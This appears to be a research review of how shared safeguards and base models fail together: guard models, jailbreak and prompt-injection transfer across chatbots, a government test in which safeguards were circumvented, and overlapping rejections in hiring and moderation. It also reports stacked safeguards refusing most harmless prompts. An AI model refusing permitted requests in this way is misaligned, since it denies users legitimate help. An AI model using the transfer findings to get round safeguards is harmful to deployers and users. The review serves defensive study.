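How well the guard model worked depended heavily on the test. In the adversarial test described above, it cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3%. In a second kind of adversarial test, 19% of attempts got past it, even though that test tried only about a thirtieth as many messages for each behaviour. Of the 64 attempts that got past the guard in at least one of the two tests, only three did so in both.

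The second test succeeded 22% of the time against the unprotected model and 19% of the time with the guard, so the guard seems to have added little protection in that test. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because runs against a safeguard could build on messages that had already worked against the unprotected model.

If the content one filter misses changes this much from test to test, its overlap with what another filter misses can change too. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a measure of overlap applies only to the combination of safeguards, attacker and base model that was tested. A bank can't assume two filters that complemented each other in a published test will do so against its own attackers.

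Results also changed with the base model. Adversarial tests succeeded against unprotected Llama 2 on only about 15% of behaviours. With so few successes, the baseline correlation between pairs of runs ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, too unstable for a useful comparison. No attempts out of 300 got through the full stack. Without the guard model, 6.3% got through the other six combined, compared with 5.3% for the strongest of those six alone.

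### The cost in false refusals

Extra safeguards can also block legitimate users. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave the stack 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones. Vicuna refused 8 of them without safeguards, 26 with the guard model, and 39 with the instruction that encourages refusal. The whole stack refused 83, more than the 60 one would expect from counting the prompts refused with at least one safeguard in separate tests.

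No safeguard on its own had made the model refuse the other 23 prompts. Chance could explain the gap in the adversarial tests, but it can't explain this one, because the prompts were fixed and all three runs gave the same result. Two of the safeguards change how the base model answers instead of just blocking messages, and together they can produce refusals that neither produces alone.

Using all seven safeguards instead of the guard model alone raised false refusals from 26% to 83%, while the share of adversarial tests that succeeded fell only from 3.0% to 2.3%. The full stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts in a separate set. Both sets came from safety benchmarks, and a bank's customers mostly ask about less sensitive subjects, so they would probably get fewer refusals.

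The safeguards' refusals overlapped, so at least one safeguard led to a refusal on 60 of the 100 prompts, rather than the 81 expected if they had been independent. A second filter that makes different mistakes can catch more harmful messages, but it can also turn away customers whose harmless messages the first would have let through.

### Refusals by the filter and by the model

A filter can block many messages and still add little protection. On Llama 2, one of the probes blocked 514 of the 800 shared messages but hardly changed which ones succeeded, because the model would have refused most of the blocked messages anyway.

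Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated a guard's refusals from those of the model behind it. When a guard blocks a prompt, the product returns a fixed refusal message and never consults the base model. Researchers can therefore count these messages and attribute all other refusals to the model. Zhang and colleagues did this for WildGuard in front of two open models, using 100 prompts for each combination of model and test:

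| What WildGuard received | Blocked by WildGuard | Refused by the model | WildGuard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request outside the text channel | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| An adversarial prompt, as sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the adversarial prompt | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The situation in the last row can't occur in a real product, because an attacker wouldn't supply the plain request. It can occur in a study if the researchers' software gives the guard the wrong version of the prompt, which makes WildGuard look much stronger than it is. Only 1% of adversarial prompts succeeded when WildGuard was given the plain request, compared with 25–48% when it received what an attacker would send. Zhang and colleagues inspected other research teams' software and found that several programs could allow this mistake, but they didn't find a published result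 that it had distorted.

A guard may block prompts that the model would have refused anyway, so its share of refusals doesn't measure the harm it prevents. To measure that, Zhang and colleagues compared each product with and without the guard. With the adversarial prompts as sent, WildGuard lowered their success rate by 9 to 20 percentage points, though the drop in one of the four comparisons could have been due to chance.

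WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 both miss harmful requests that arrive outside the text channel, because they can process only text. Given 100 plainly harmful requests as text, WildGuard blocked all of them and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81. When the same requests arrived outside the text channel, neither guard blocked any. A guard that covers both channels blocked 99 in each.

Such a gap is easy to overlook if the base model refuses most requests by itself. With a text-only guard, one model refused 91 of the 100 requests, and none of those refusals came from the guard. With the guard that covers both channels, all 100 requests were refused, 99 of them by the guard.

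How much harm gets through a shared gap depends on the base model. With either text-only guard, 4% of the requests outside the text channel succeeded on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, compared with about 60% on Mistral's Pixtral, the same as with no guard. If a deployer using Qwen3-VL and another using Pixtral share one of these guards, its gap may go unnoticed at the first and cause serious harm at the second. The first deployer would also be exposed if it switched to a base model that refuses less.

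## Whether one jailbreak works on many products

A jailbreak that defeats one bank's chatbot becomes a systemic problem only if it also works on other companies' products. Researchers say a jailbreak transfers when it was made for one model and also works on another. The amount of transfer to expect depends on what the products have in common. They may run the same base model, different models trained from the same teacher model, or models with no known connection. Most transfer tests use models alone, so a product's safeguards may still stop a jailbreak that works on its model.

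### Products on the same base model

An attack that works on a model once may fail on an identical copy, probably because language models choose their words partly at random. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected successful attacks from a public competition and later repeated them on the same models. Many failed the second time, and success rates of around 50% were typical for several models. A 50% transfer rate between two models can therefore be as high as the success rate for repeating the attack on the original model.

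Deployers who fine-tune the same base model end up with different models, but these may still share weaknesses. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One Leak Away*. They made five versions of each of eight open chat models by training it further on general instructions, programming or school mathematics. Jailbreaks made on a parent model worked better on its descendants than jailbreaks made on unrelated models did. The most effective attack that needed no access to the descendants succeeded on both parent and descendant in 63% to 89% of attempts, depending on the parent.

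The fine-tuned models still refused nearly all harmful requests in plain wording, so the extra training had left the original model's weaknesses in place rather than simply destroying its safeguards. Further training on human feedback helped a little, but the same attack still succeeded 54% to 76% of the time. The models were small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and their extra training made only one pass through the new data. A deployer that retrains its model more heavily might remove more of these weaknesses.

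### How many attacks it takes to break a group of models

Transfer tests usually follow one attack at a time, but a real attacker can use several. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, therefore asked how many different attacks it takes to break a chosen share of a model pool, a set of models that researchers study together. Their measure, systemic adversarial robustness, is

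score = (smallest number of attacks that together break the chosen share) / (number of models in the pool)

A model counts as broken if at least one of the attacks works on it. A low score means that a few attacks are enough to break the chosen share of models. If no set of attacks can do that, the score is 1.

For example, take a pool of six models and three attacks. Attack A breaks models 1 to 4, attack B breaks models 4 and 5, and attack C breaks only model 6. Attack A alone covers two thirds of the pool, for a score of 1/6, or 0.17. Breaking the whole pool takes all three attacks, for a score of 3/6, or 0.5. These scores lie between two extremes:

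| Pool of six models | Score for two thirds of the pool | Score for the whole pool |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| The example with attacks A, B and C | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Every model needs its own attack | 0.67 | 1 |

An attacker can break every model in all three pools, so tests of one model at a time would find no difference between them.

The score for part of the pool matters because some attackers don't need the whole pool. In the earlier example, an exploit costs $100,000 and earns $500 per deployer. If 100 deployers use each of these six models, attack A earns $200,000. Attack B then adds only model 5, and attack C only model 6. Each adds $50,000, less than it costs, so an attacker who wants a profit stops after A. A saboteur who wants to disrupt every service would pay for all three.

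Nobody can list every possible attack, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate step by step the smallest number of attacks needed to break every model. They look for one attack that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside, and look for another attack on the rest. This method can overestimate the number. If one attack breaks models 1, 2 and 3 and another breaks 4, 5 and 6, two attacks are enough. But if a third attack breaks models 2, 3, 4 and 5, they would choose it first and then need two more to break models 1 and 6.

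The researchers proved a limit on this error:

estimated number ≤ (1 + ln t / α) × true number

Here t is the number of models the attacks have to break, and α measures the quality of the search. At each step, the search finds an attack that breaks at least α times as many models as the best possible attack would. For eight models and a perfect search (α = 1), the estimate is at most 3.1 times the true number. Real searches are imperfect and nobody can measure α, so the guarantee gives no firm figure for them. The estimate can be too high but never too low, so a pool may be easier to break than its score suggests.

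### What models inherit from a common teacher

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used their measure to test whether distillation gives different models the same weaknesses. They took 20 models of varied design that recognise handwritten digits and trained them all on one teacher model's labels for 240,000 images. Afterwards, breaking 85% of the models took substantially fewer attacks, although each model alone was about as hard to break as before.

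They then turned to language models, training them first on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 and then on those of Claude Opus 4.6. One pool had eight models from five developers. Another had five of Alibaba's Qwen models and one Llama model. The table shows the estimated number of attacks, averaged over 100 harmful requests:

| Target | Before | After DeepSeek-R1 | After both teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
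| All eight models | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Half of the eight | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| All six models | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Half of the six | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

Even before this training, about two attacks were enough to break half of the eight models. It would have taken four if every model had needed its own attack. Models from different developers can therefore share many weaknesses without this extra round of distillation, though some may already have shared teachers or training data.

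DeepSeek-R1's outputs made the bigger difference to the pool of eight, and Claude's to the pool of six. Because the models always learned from DeepSeek-R1 first, it is unclear from the results which teacher passes on more weaknesses. The six original models were also base versions without safety training, and may have been so easy to jailbreak at the start that the first teacher could hardly make them more vulnerable.

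After ten small models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, a score for how hard it was to break 85% of them fell by 15.0%, while their individual robustness fell by only 5.3%. The group score also began to fall earlier in training. A developer that tested only its own model could have missed most of the change.

Part of the fall in the larger pools may nevertheless come from weaker models rather than more similar ones. When the search can't break the chosen share of a pool, the pool gets the maximum score, as if every model had needed its own attack. Imagine that the search fails for half of the requests and needs an average of 2.8 attacks for the others. The average for eight models is then

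(0.5 × 8) + (0.5 × 2.8) = 5.4

If extra training weakens the models until the search fails for only a quarter of requests, the average becomes

(0.25 × 8) + (0.75 × 2.8) = 4.1

These invented figures almost match the real averages before and after DeepSeek-R1, yet the successful searches take just as many attacks as before. The results for the digit programs and the small language models are better evidence of shared weakness because their individual robustness changed much less.

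A more decisive experiment would include a second pool in which each model learns from a different teacher. If that pool's score fell just as far, the shared teacher couldn't be the cause. The digit programs also trained on the same images, which might have made them more alike even if different teachers had supplied the labels.

The language-model results come from open models, and the main tests used full access to their weights, which outsiders don't have for closed models such as ChatGPT. A single automatic judge, built on Llama 2, classified answers as harmful or harmless. If that judge misclassifies a certain style of answer, it will do so for every model that picked up the style from the same teacher, and those models will appear to share failures. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found the same trend with other kinds of attack, but they used the same judge.

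Teacher models and their students can also share weaknesses. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) trained three students on answers that teachers from other model families gave to only harmless instructions. In all three pairs, strong jailbreaks for the student became more likely to work on the teacher. A developer therefore can't rule out shared weaknesses by removing harmful material from the teacher's answers. A flaw in a small distilled model may also point to a similar flaw in the larger model that taught it.

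### Models with no known connection

Angell and colleagues also compared 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. To measure how similar two models are, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and compared their internal representations, the numbers a model turns text into. Two models count as similar if they place the same prompts close together. They then measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted whether it would work on the other.

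The predictions were generally better for more similar models, and no highly similar pair had weak transfer. The pattern was clearest among models with at least 14 billion parameters. But some dissimilar pairs also had strong transfer, so a deployer that chooses a second model with very different representations may still be open to the same jailbreaks. The deployer would also need access to both models' internals to compare their representations.

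Attacks transferred unevenly between models in a prompt injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, most of them released in 2025, and 8,648 succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others.

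Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model, with 0.5% of the attempts on it succeeding in the competition. The 44 attacks in the sample that broke it worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that broke Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 1% of the time, but they worked on other weak models 25% to 64% of the time.

Differences in strength could produce this pattern even if the models had nothing in common. Suppose each attack has a certain strength, each model has a certain resistance, and an attack works whenever its strength exceeds the model's resistance. Any attack that breaks the most resistant model then breaks all the others, while most attacks that break the weakest model work on no others. Because one attack can break every model, the pool gets the lowest possible score for systemic adversarial robustness.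 A low score is therefore evidence that deployers are exposed to the same attack, but not that a shared component is the cause. Item difficulty complicates the evidence on wrong answers in much the same way.

It is hard to tell from these results whether attacks transfer better between models from the same company or whether some attacks are just stronger. Attacks that had broken Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on Claude Opus 4.5 more than 10% of the time, compared with 1% to 5% for attacks that had broken GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4. Anthropic makes both Claude models, so they may share a weakness. But Sonnet was also the second most robust model, so the attacks that broke it may have been stronger, and attacks that had broken Claude Haiku 4.5, another Anthropic model, worked on Opus no more than 10% of the time.

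The competition's results may also overstate how well attacks transfer between models. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, and a few skilled people produced many of the successes. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers an earlier contest, also reported "high transferability and universality" among successful attacks.

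These results suggest that a deployer is better off moving to a more robust model than to one that is merely different. If a bank replaced one weak model with another, many of the old attacks would still work, whereas only 2.5% of the attacks in the whole sample would have succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. But attacks strong enough to break the most robust model are also the most likely to work everywhere, so a company that discovers one has good reason to warn its competitors.

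Some attacks hardly transfer between guard models. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested four guard models that check images, using harmless pictures slightly altered to cause false alarms. The pictures fooled the guard they were meant for 75.6% to 85.9% of the time, but the other guards only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between the guards' vision encoders, the parts that turn an image into numbers.

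Variety would help a great deal against this attack, because deployers using the targeted guard would tend to block the altered picture, while those using one of the other three would nearly always accept it. The result may not apply to jailbreaks, since this attack makes a guard block harmless content rather than allow harmful content. Shi and colleagues also saw low transfer as an advantage for the attacker, who might want to disrupt a competitor's service without disrupting their own. An attacker who wanted the pictures to work on many guards might achieve more transfer.

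### Four chatbots in a government test

In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, released *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814). Its investigators had covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. In less than 12 hours, each chatbot gave them feasible information for planning a violent attack. The chatbots' safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. The investigators checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. None of it was new, but the chatbots turned it into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months.

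The four failures show a common weakness but don't establish that it has a common cause. The investigators randomly assigned each chatbot to one of two scenarios and tested it once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Each scenario was used on two chatbots. The test therefore can't show whether a jailbreak that worked on ChatGPT, for instance, would have worked on Gemini.

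Four failures out of four are also weak evidence of correlation. If each chatbot had a 95% chance of failing, independently of the others, all four would fail 81% of the time. To detect correlation, investigators would need tests that some chatbots pass, and they would have to try the same prompts on all four several times. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. If those improvements work, new tests might produce enough passes to show whether the remaining failures occur together.

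## Whether the same people are turned away everywhere

A filter that wrongly blocks 2% of messages is a small nuisance if it blocks different people each time, but if it always blocks the same people and every other product uses the same filter, those people are blocked everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues call this outcome homogenisation, and in 2022 they proposed a way to measure it. Their component-sharing hypothesis predicts this kind of harm when systems share components.

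### A ratio for failing everywhere

The measure compares how many people fail with every decision-maker to how many would do so if the decisions were independent:

outcome homogenisation = (share of people who fail everywhere) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Here f₁ to fₖ are the failure rates of the k decision-makers. Independent decisions would give a value of 1, and a higher value means that failures fall on the same people more often than they would by chance.

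*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three companies that each wrongly reject two of ten good candidates. If their decisions were independent, all three would reject 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of candidates. If they all reject the same two people, the share is 20%, which is 25 times as high. If each company rejects different people, no one is rejected by all three. Each company's error rate is 20% in both of these last two cases.

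The highest possible ratio is larger when the systems fail less often, so a large ratio can occur even when very few people are turned away everywhere. If three identical systems each fail half the time, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.125 = 4. If they each fail 1% of the time, it is 0.01 / 0.000001 = 10,000.

### Shared training data and shared base models

Bommasani and colleagues tested the effect of shared training data on three datasets, including US census records and German credit records. With the census records, they trained separate models to predict whether a person had a job, had health insurance and had an income above a certain level relative to the poverty line. In one version of the experiment, they trained all the models on the same sample of people, and in the other, they trained each model on its own sample from the same records. The models' error rates were almost identical in the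 two versions, but sharing a sample generally made them fail the same people more often. In a few comparisons, it made no difference or had the opposite effect.

The census models' errors were concentrated on the same individuals more than on the same racial groups. For racial groups the ratio stayed close to 1, so an audit that compared only average results by race would have found little wrong.

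Shared base models gave mixed results. In one test, models predicted from photographs of celebrities whether the person was wearing earrings or a necklace. Models built on CLIP, a base model for images, failed on the same people less often than models trained from scratch. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the models trained from scratch all learned the quirks of the celebrity photographs, the only images they were trained on. CLIP was trained on a much larger set of images, which may have kept the models built on it from learning those quirks.

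How developers adapted the base model also mattered. With both images and text, models overlapped most when developers left the base model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on its output. For text, retraining just 0.08% of the base model's parameters reduced the overlap about as much as retraining all of them. Two guard models built from Llama could therefore share many or few of its faults, depending on how their developers trained them, and counting the parameters they share wouldn't be enough to tell which.

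### Commercial systems that fail together

Toups and colleagues moved from laboratory models to products on sale. They used an existing record of nine commercial systems from six companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Three systems recognised emotions in faces, three recognised spoken commands and three judged whether a text was positive or negative. The record covered eleven datasets and the years 2020 to 2022. On every dataset, all three systems failed together more often than independent systems would have. The ratios below follow from the published error rates:

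| Dataset | Errors of the best system | All three fail, if independent | All three fail, observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFDB (faces) | 28.3% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4 |
| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| WAIMAI (text) | 11.0% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |
| FLUENT (speech) | 1.9% | 0.004% | 1.0% | 260 |

The ratios differ widely, but in all four rows both other systems also failed on just over half of the cases the best system got wrong. Across all eleven datasets, that share ranged from 13% to 67%. The share is more useful than the ratio to someone whom the best product fails, because it is the chance that switching won't help.

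Updates did little for the people whom every system failed. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system cut its errors on the WAIMAI texts by 303. It fixed its errors on 78 texts that both rivals got wrong but made new errors on 78 others that both rivals got wrong, so the number of joint failures stayed the same. When a system improved, on average only 10% of its corrections were on items that both rivals had got wrong, although such items made up 27% of its earlier errors.

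Item difficulty may explain much of the overlap. Toups and colleagues could fit the data by assuming that systems fail independently but about a quarter of items are some 3.5 times as hard as average. Three unrelated systems with error rates of 20% would then fail on 70% of the hard items and about 3% of the rest. All three would fail on

(0.25 × 0.7³) + (0.75 × 0.033³) = 8.6%

of items, more than ten times the 0.8% expected if every item were equally hard. Toups and colleagues consider this much difficulty extreme. They also found photographs that defeated all three systems although nearly all human labellers agreed on the emotion. They couldn't test whether shared parts were to blame, because the companies reveal so little about how they build their systems.

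People can also fail on the same cases. When two AI models and two dermatologists judged 656 images of skin lesions, the dermatologists' results overlapped even more than the models' did. But the models' overlap depended on skin colour. On the darkest skin, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than independent models would have, and on the lightest skin, 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists' overlap did not differ significantly by skin colour.

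### One vendor for 156 employers

The best evidence from real decisions is about hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies the records of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers. The records cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in the role from random people in pymetrics' database. The model then recommends an applicant or doesn't. On average, 41.8% of applications got no recommendation. The researchers count this as a rejection because the average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read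 in full.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. As a rough guide, if every position independently rejected half of its applicants, the figures would be about 6% and 0.1%. The researchers also calculated what chance would produce given each position's actual rejection rate, and found that significantly more people were rejected everywhere. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 21 people, but the true rate is still probably between 2% and 6%.

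Forty-two models served more than one company, but very few people applied to two companies that used the same one, so most of the overlap in rejections must come from different models that judged people alike. One likely reason is that pymetrics stores each applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so someone who plays badly once takes the same results into every application for most of a year. The models also share some training data, because the random people they learn from all come from one database. An employer that wanted to give applicants a fresh chance might therefore need a different test as well as a different model.

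The study also compared selection rates by race. US regulators may investigate an employer if it selects one group less than 80% as often as the group it selects most and the gap is too large to be chance. Over all applications, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of those from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, well within the 80% limit. But 10.6% of individual positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions failed. Most people in the data didn't state their race, so the researchers expect the true extent of these disparities to be greater.

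### Whether anyone is shut out completely

An applicant with ten rejections might have succeeded with an eleventh application. To test this, the researchers chose 1,000 applicants at random and had pymetrics run their stored results through 495 models, which worked for 939 of them. Each of the 939 got recommendations from at least 52 models.

The simulation doesn't support the fear that a shared vendor shuts some people out of every job. It can't rule out rare cases, because a group making up 0.3% of all applicants, or about 10,000 people, could be missing from a sample of 939. The 495 models also cover very different jobs, so a financial analyst might be recommended only for jobs that are of little use to them, such as warehouse work.

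A more realistic version limited each person to models that had assessed at least one of the same applicants as a model that had actually assessed that person. This left an average of 145 models per person, from which the researchers drew at random. Each person had to make 25 applications before the share with no recommendation fell below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

That threshold is an average, and 0.1% of 939 people is about one person, so it depends heavily on the few people recommended least often. The applicant with 52 recommendations would have a 6% chance of getting none from 25 models picked at random from the 495. Most people would need only a handful of applications to get a recommendation. A recommendation only gets an application to a recruiter, so getting a job would usually take more applications.

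### Weak applicants or shared mistakes

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues compared pymetrics with an earlier experiment in which the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, which used a mixture of human and automated screening. The results fitted well with firms deciding independently. For example, if decisions were independent, 6.4% of invented applicants with ten applications would be expected to hear back from nobody, and 3.2% (four out of 124) did. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra overlap at pymetrics may be specific to having one central vendor.

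The comparison is weaker than it looks. Kline and colleagues designed their CVs to be equally appealing, so no invented applicant was much weaker than another. Real applicants differ, and those differences alone can produce long runs of rejections. Suppose half of all applicants are strong and face a 30% chance of rejection at each firm, while the other half are weak and face a 70% chance. The firms share nothing and decide independently. On average they reject 50% of applicants, but the share of people with ten rejections out of ten is

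(0.5 × 0.3¹⁰) + (0.5 × 0.7¹⁰) = 1.4%

which is 14 times the 0.1% expected if all applicants were alike. The pymetrics data include no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so they can't show how much of the 4% comes from weak applicants and how much from good ones whom the games misjudged. A fairer comparison would follow real people who applied to firms with unrelated screening systems.

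The data also don't show whom employers interviewed or hired after the recommendations, or whether people with no recommendation found work at firms that didn't use pymetrics. Most applicants (84%) applied only once through pymetrics and may have applied many times elsewhere. If the number of jobs is fixed, as Hedden and Raghavan argue, long runs of rejections don't mean that more people are out of work overall.

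### Ten language models as recruiters

Employers increasingly screen applicants with general language models made by many companies. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten open models, each from a different developer, to choose between pairs of invented applicants for 76 occupations. They counted an applicant as shut out if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other person. If each model's usual preference were decided by an independent coin toss, 1.1% of applicants would be shut out. If the ten models were identical, about half would be, since one person in each pair has to lose.

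The share of applicants rejected by every model rose from 5.6% to 17.3% after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Most of the increase seems to come from better assessments of applicants, because the trained models gave more weight to skills, experience and degrees, and so more often rated the same candidate as stronger. Rejection by every model can therefore become more common as models improve.

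But some of the agreement among the models was unfair. Bone and colleagues gave otherwise identical applicants different names and graduation dates. The trained models shut out 20.1% of applicants over 40 and 14.5% of younger ones. In eight of the ten models, training had worsened the bias against older applicants. An older applicant who tried an employer using a different supplier's model would probably face the same bias. The applicants were short lists of traits rather than full CVs, so the size of the effect in real hiring is unknown.

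### The same speakers on many platforms

With safety classifiers, the people turned away are those whose harmless posts keep getting blocked. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the evidence that this happens to particular communities. Classifiers have been up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive when they were written in African American English. One widely used toxicity scorer rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists, apparently because it scored playful insults as real ones. Researchers who trained classifiers on five separate Twitter datasets found racial bias in all five, so a platform might not avoid the problem by choosing a filter trained on different data.

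Sabadin and colleagues also tested five open systems on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it. The systems flagged 26% to 61% of the English sentences. Three of the five were guard models designed for a different task, judging requests to chatbots. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells safety software.

Many platforms do rent the same filters. In 2021 Google's Perspective API handled 500 million requests a day, and its customers have included The New York Times and Vox Media. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested it in 2024 along with four other commercial services. The table shows the percentage of harmless texts that each service wrongly flagged in two of their four datasets:

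| Service | HateXplain (short posts) | ToxiGen (mostly machine-written) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 44.2 | 7.2 |
| Google Natural Language | 76.8 | 39.1 |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 41.1 | 5.6 |
| Perspective | 42.3 | 1.2 |

These rates limit how many of the same harmless texts all five services can have flagged. For ToxiGen, the limit is 1.2%, because Perspective flagged no more than that, though it also missed 75% of the hateful texts. For HateXplain, the share of harmless texts that all five flagged could be anything from 0% to 41%, and it would be 3.6% if their mistakes were independent.

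One result suggests that the services share a bias. Hartmann and colleagues took sentences that mentioned a minority and swapped in the majority group, for example "straight" for "gay". Every service gave higher hate scores, on average, to the sentences that mentioned LGBTQ people than to the majority versions, though a higher score doesn't always lead to a block. For other groups the pattern varied, and sentences with Latino terms often scored lower than the same sentences with "white".

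Few studies, if any, follow the same speakers, or even the same posts, across several platforms. Hartmann and colleagues' main results cover one service at a time, and their datasets record which group a text is about but not who wrote it. The idea that a shared classifier silences the same people everywhere is therefore still a guess, though a reasonable one where platforms use the same service with similar thresholds.

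Suppose filters wrongly flag 20% of posts in some dialect and 10% of other posts. If five platforms share one filter and one threshold, all five block the same 20% of the dialect's posts. If they use five filters with the same bias but otherwise independent errors, all five block only 0.03% of the dialect's posts. That is still 32 times the rate for other posts, but the dialect's speakers could nearly always find a platform that accepts what they wrote. Hartmann and colleagues ran the same datasets through all five services they tested, so counting the harmless texts that all five flagged would be an easy first step towards finding out which case is closer to the truth.

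## What happens when a shared classifier changes or shuts down

Perspective, one of the five services that Hartmann's team tested, will shut down on 31 December 2026, according to the *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* from Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it. Jigsaw won't offer customers direct help with moving to another tool. It says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and fewer people want a separate tool for this task. Customers can move to a general language model, as one forum operator suggests in the thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, or to an open model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which no supplier can withdraw.

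### Who depended on Perspective

Perspective has been free since its launch in 2017. A customer sends a short text and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. Jigsaw (2021) announced that Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day and described how customers used the scores. The New York Times used them to decide which comments its moderators should read first, and was able to open about a third more articles to comments. FACEIT, a European gaming platform, used them to warn or ban players, who could appeal to a person. The same mistaken score could therefore delay a comment on one site and get somebody banned from another.

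Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic also used Perspective to test their models' outputs and to cut harmful text from training data, as Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman explained in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). Academic researchers relied on it too: *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 140 used it as a measurement tool, including 50 that studied online discussions, 29 that filtered training data and 61 that evaluated language models.

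Customers who switch from Perspective to another classifier can't assume their old threshold will still work. A Perspective score doesn't correspond to anything outside the system, such as the share of readers who would object to a comment, so a threshold of 0.8 may block very different comments with another classifier. Some replacements would also leave customers dependent on a single provider again. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI's moderation service is free, has a fixed list of categories and offers a "latest" version that OpenAI can change.

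### Scores that moved while the texts stayed the same

Jigsaw retrained Perspective over the years without giving customers version numbers. Customers couldn't stay on an old version or tell which version had produced a score. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but warned that it couldn't announce them all. It had good reason to retrain, because slurs and coded insults change.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how changes to a shared classifier affected scores on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to provoke language models into toxic replies. The set's creators had scored the openings by September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them in February 2023, the number with a toxicity score above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to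 11,676.

That fall probably overstates the change for ordinary comments. The creators had chosen equal numbers of sentences from each quarter of the old scale. Very toxic sentences are rare, so the top quarter probably included many that the old version had scored too high. A new version with different errors would give those sentences lower scores even if it were no more lenient.

Smaller changes still reordered HELM, a Stanford leaderboard that had stored each model's answers along with the toxicity scores they got when the model was added. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the answers in April 2023, when HELM was about six months old. The share of toxic answers changed for 13 of the 37 models. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, though its answers were the same. A deployer that used the old ranking to choose the least toxic model would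 have relied partly on differences in when HELM had scored the models.

After Perspective shuts down, nobody will be able to repeat such a check on new texts. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers will still be able to compare later classifiers with Perspective on those texts.

Customers also relied on one company's definition of toxicity. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude and drives people away, but its instructions let labellers call a comment toxic for either reason alone. The link between toxicity and leaving is doubtful, because in one experiment people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. Scores also varied between languages. Perspective gave the same insult 0.10 in Hindi and 0.97 in English. Hartmann and colleagues caution that these faults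 are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about its system, and that closed rivals may be no better.

### One classifier as target and judge

Some developers used Perspective to filter or label a model's training data, then used it to grade the finished model. Using the same classifier for both can hide whatever it misses.

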